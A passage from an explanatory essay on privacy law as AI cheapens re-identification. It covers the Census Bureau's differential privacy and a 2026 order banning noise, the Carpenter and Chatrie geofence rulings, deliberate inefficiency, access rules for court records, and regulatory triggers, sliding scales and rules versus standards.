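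Some complaints were fair. The noise left some blocks with residents but no occupied homes, and local officials could not tell which small figures to trust. Others questioned the method's legitimacy. In April 2026, Benjamin Osborne of the Center for Renewing America, a conservative policy group, wrote that the government had replaced real communities with "statistical fiction", according to Beecher Local's *Census Bureau plans 2030 count as 2020 lawsuit continues* (2026). The Bureau adopted the method during the first Trump administration.

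On 4 June 2026 the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) banned adding noise to any statistical product of the Census Bureau or the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The order's preferred method is coarsening, or publishing less detail, for example by rounding figures or grouping ages. Withholding figures is a last resort. The ban also covers two older techniques, swapping records between similar households and publishing synthetic data, according to the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026). The censuses of 1990, 2000 and 2010 used swapping.

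The order cannot override Title 13, so if coarsening a table doesn't protect people well enough, the Bureau has to publish still less. In NPR's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), John Abowd, the Bureau's former chief scientist, predicts that most mapmakers would find the resulting redistricting data unusable. In *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis*, Johnson and Bowen see a return towards the standards of the 1980 census, which the Bureau had called insufficient after its simulated attacks.

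Dwork (2026), one of the inventors of differential privacy, objected to the order in a blog post cosigned by other leaders in the field. The privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines argues in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that taking away a tool does not remove the trade-off between accuracy and privacy. In *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026), the Association of Public Data Users expects less privacy, less usable data or both, and reports that the American Community Survey, the Bureau's large yearly survey, has been delayed indefinitely.

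The Bureau disputes some of this alarm. Its leaders told statisticians in August that they were not discontinuing any data products (Hart, 2026, *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*). Most of its economic indicators never relied on noise, and it plans to publish trial data for the 2030 census in mid-2027. The North Carolina Office of State Budget and Management (2026), whose work depends on local figures, notes that the order left open most decisions about how to apply it.

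Of the designs described here, only differential privacy was built to withstand any improvement in AI, and politicians ended its use within eight years of its adoption. It needs political support as well as a proof, because ordinary users can't check its guarantee and it makes familiar numbers look wrong. Like Richter and Kusner's method, it suits only statistics.

### Courts that restore the balance

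The legal scholar Orin Kerr named another kind of adaptation in *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2011). The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government. Kerr argues that judges tighten the rules when a new technology makes it much easier for the police to gather evidence, and loosen them when technology helps criminals, to restore the earlier balance. For example, the Supreme Court let police search cars without a warrant in the 1920s because a suspect could drive away while an officer looked for a judge.

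*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) is a clear case of the law tightening. Police had obtained a robbery suspect's phone-location records from his wireless carriers without a warrant. The Court held that getting seven days of these records was a search, and it based this constitutional protection on the difficulty and cost of surveillance in the past. Following someone for a long period had once been "difficult and costly and therefore rarely undertaken", so people could reasonably expect that nobody was doing it.

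Geofence warrants came next. The police choose a place and a time, and a company tells them which phones were there. After a man robbed a credit union in Virginia in 2019, officers asked Google for data on every phone within 150 metres in the hour around the robbery. Google gave them location records for 19 users, without names. The officers narrowed these to nine, and Google supplied a longer record of those users' movements, still without names. The officers then asked for the names of three users. One was Okello Chatrie, whom prosecutors charged with the robbery.

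In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026, six of the nine Supreme Court justices agreed that the police had conducted a search. Justice Kagan wrote for five of them. The government argued that two hours of location data revealed too little to count, and she answered that the Fourth Amendment has no grace period. An officer can choose the two hours that matter from a complete record, so a short extract does little to limit the intrusion. The government also argued that users had given Google the data voluntarily. Kagan replied that the company had repeatedly prompted users to share it and warned some that their devices would not "work correctly" otherwise.

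Removing names did not take the records outside the Fourth Amendment. The nine users' data showed trips to private homes, a school and a hospital, and a home address is often enough to identify someone.

The ruling has not yet helped Chatrie. The Court left the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was good enough at each step, and whether prosecutors may use the evidence anyway because the officers relied on the warrant in good faith. Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result but would have treated the location history as Chatrie's property. In dissent, Justice Alito warned of "seismic waves" in the law. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* describes that warning as overblown and the ruling as a modest extension of Carpenter.

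The timing is less encouraging, because the Court ruled ten years after Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016. Google received 982 of these warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. It had already closed off this source of data a year before the ruling by moving its users' location histories onto their own devices, and it says that it can no longer answer such warrants.

The ruling also does not clearly help an anonymous speaker. A lawyer could argue that reading thousands of scattered posts to identify their author, like following a car on public roads, used to be too expensive to do often. But Kagan relied heavily on the fact that phone users do not really share their location with anyone. People publish posts for others to read, so a court would probably not consider it a search when an officer gives them to an AI agent. The argument would be stronger against a system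 that searched for one face across a city's cameras, because that would reconstruct a person's movements. Neither case binds a private employer.

### Restoring the cost on purpose

*Desirable Inefficiency* (2018), by Paul Ohm and Jonathan Frankle, describes systems that designers deliberately made slower or more wasteful to protect some human value. One example is the stock exchange IEX, which delays orders by 350 microseconds by passing them through 38 miles of coiled cable. That is long enough to remove some of the fastest traders' advantage but too short for anyone else to notice.

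American courts already use a version of this for some records. In Social Security and immigration cases, a federal rule in force since 2007 lets anyone read the full file at the courthouse, but only the parties and their lawyers can read all of it remotely. Everyone else can see only the list of filings and the judge's decisions online. The rule deliberately keeps the trip to the clerk's counter that LLRX described in 1998, so although an AI agent can read a file in seconds, someone still has to fetch it.

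Court opinions protect privacy least, because judges describe people's illnesses and family histories in them. In 2018 a committee of federal judges suggested that these opinions use only a person's first name and last initial. Many courts now do so, but the remaining details could still identify someone with an unusual history.

A small fee can deter a broad search without burdening an ordinary reader. If a forum charged ten cents to view a profile, scanning the 89,000 accounts in Lermen and colleagues' test would cost $8,900 instead of almost nothing. A person reading five profiles would pay 50 cents. A manager with seven suspects would pay only 70 cents, so the fee would not protect whistleblowers whose employer already has a short list. Fees also keep out honest researchers, as paper files did.

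### Triggers and sliding scales

A trigger changes a legal duty automatically when some measured condition changes. HIPAA's Safe Harbor has one in its population threshold for partial ZIP codes. The threshold uses current census figures, so the list of forbidden codes changes as people move. Population changes slowly, and Safe Harbor has no similar trigger for the price of a search.

Cryptography gives a better model for keeping a standard up to date. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation built a machine for less than $250,000 that took 56 hours to break a message encrypted with DES, then the US government's standard cipher. This showed that DES no longer protected against a moderately rich attacker, and the government withdrew it in 2005. A health regulator could similarly commission a test every year in which the best available AI agent tries to identify patients from de-identified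 medical notes, and suspend HIPAA's Safe Harbor for notes once the success rate passed a set level. No country appears to do this.

Under a sliding scale, a data holder's duties grow with the risk. The GDPR requires security "appropriate to the risk", judged partly by the state of the art, and regulators have enforced this. In 2020 the ICO fined British Airways £20 million after attackers stole the details of more than 400,000 people. A theft that large tends to come to light, and the law requires companies to report serious ones. Someone who quietly identifies the people in a file has no such duty to report it, so a sliding scale alone would be less successful against re-identification.

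*Rules versus Standards* (1992), by the legal economist Louis Kaplow, argues that a precise rule takes more work to write, while a standard takes more work each time somebody applies it. Standards therefore suit unusual situations, and rules suit decisions that people make thousands of times. Hospitals release data constantly, which explains why they like a list of 18 identifiers. A rule that officials rewrite on a fixed timetable would have some advantages of both, provided they actually rewrite it, which the Common Rule's agencies seem not to have done.

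### Matching designs to laws

The table pairs each type of cost assumption with the designs that fit it best.

| Type of law | Best fit | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Moving test | Reassessment by the data holder, as in Quebec, with outside audits | Holders prefer to find that nothing has changed |
| Frozen list | A trigger based on a yearly test attack, or differential privacy for statistics | Officials may not act, and text cannot take noise |
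| Single gate | Controls on the other routes, such as brokers and bulk access | Exemptions for public records, and models that already hold the data |
| Unstated cost | Courthouse-only access for files, and rulings like *Carpenter* when the government is searching | Courts take years, and their rulings rarely bind private searchers |

Some situations fall outside all of these designs, such as when a colleague privately asks an AI system which woman made an accusation. Few legislators would want to police such questions even if they could. The law can only deal with what the colleague does next, through rules against harassment and retaliation.

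No design can also retract information that is already public, or stop people from exposing each other as donors' relatives did. The right to delete your own data gives you no control over data about your cousin.

The bans also don't protect people whom a search wrongly names. Section 171 applies when someone's steps result in data that is no longer de-identified, but a wrong guess leaves the real subject as anonymous as before. A person wrongly accused can sue for defamation if the accuser tells others, but none of these laws helps that person discover a suspicion the accuser keeps private.
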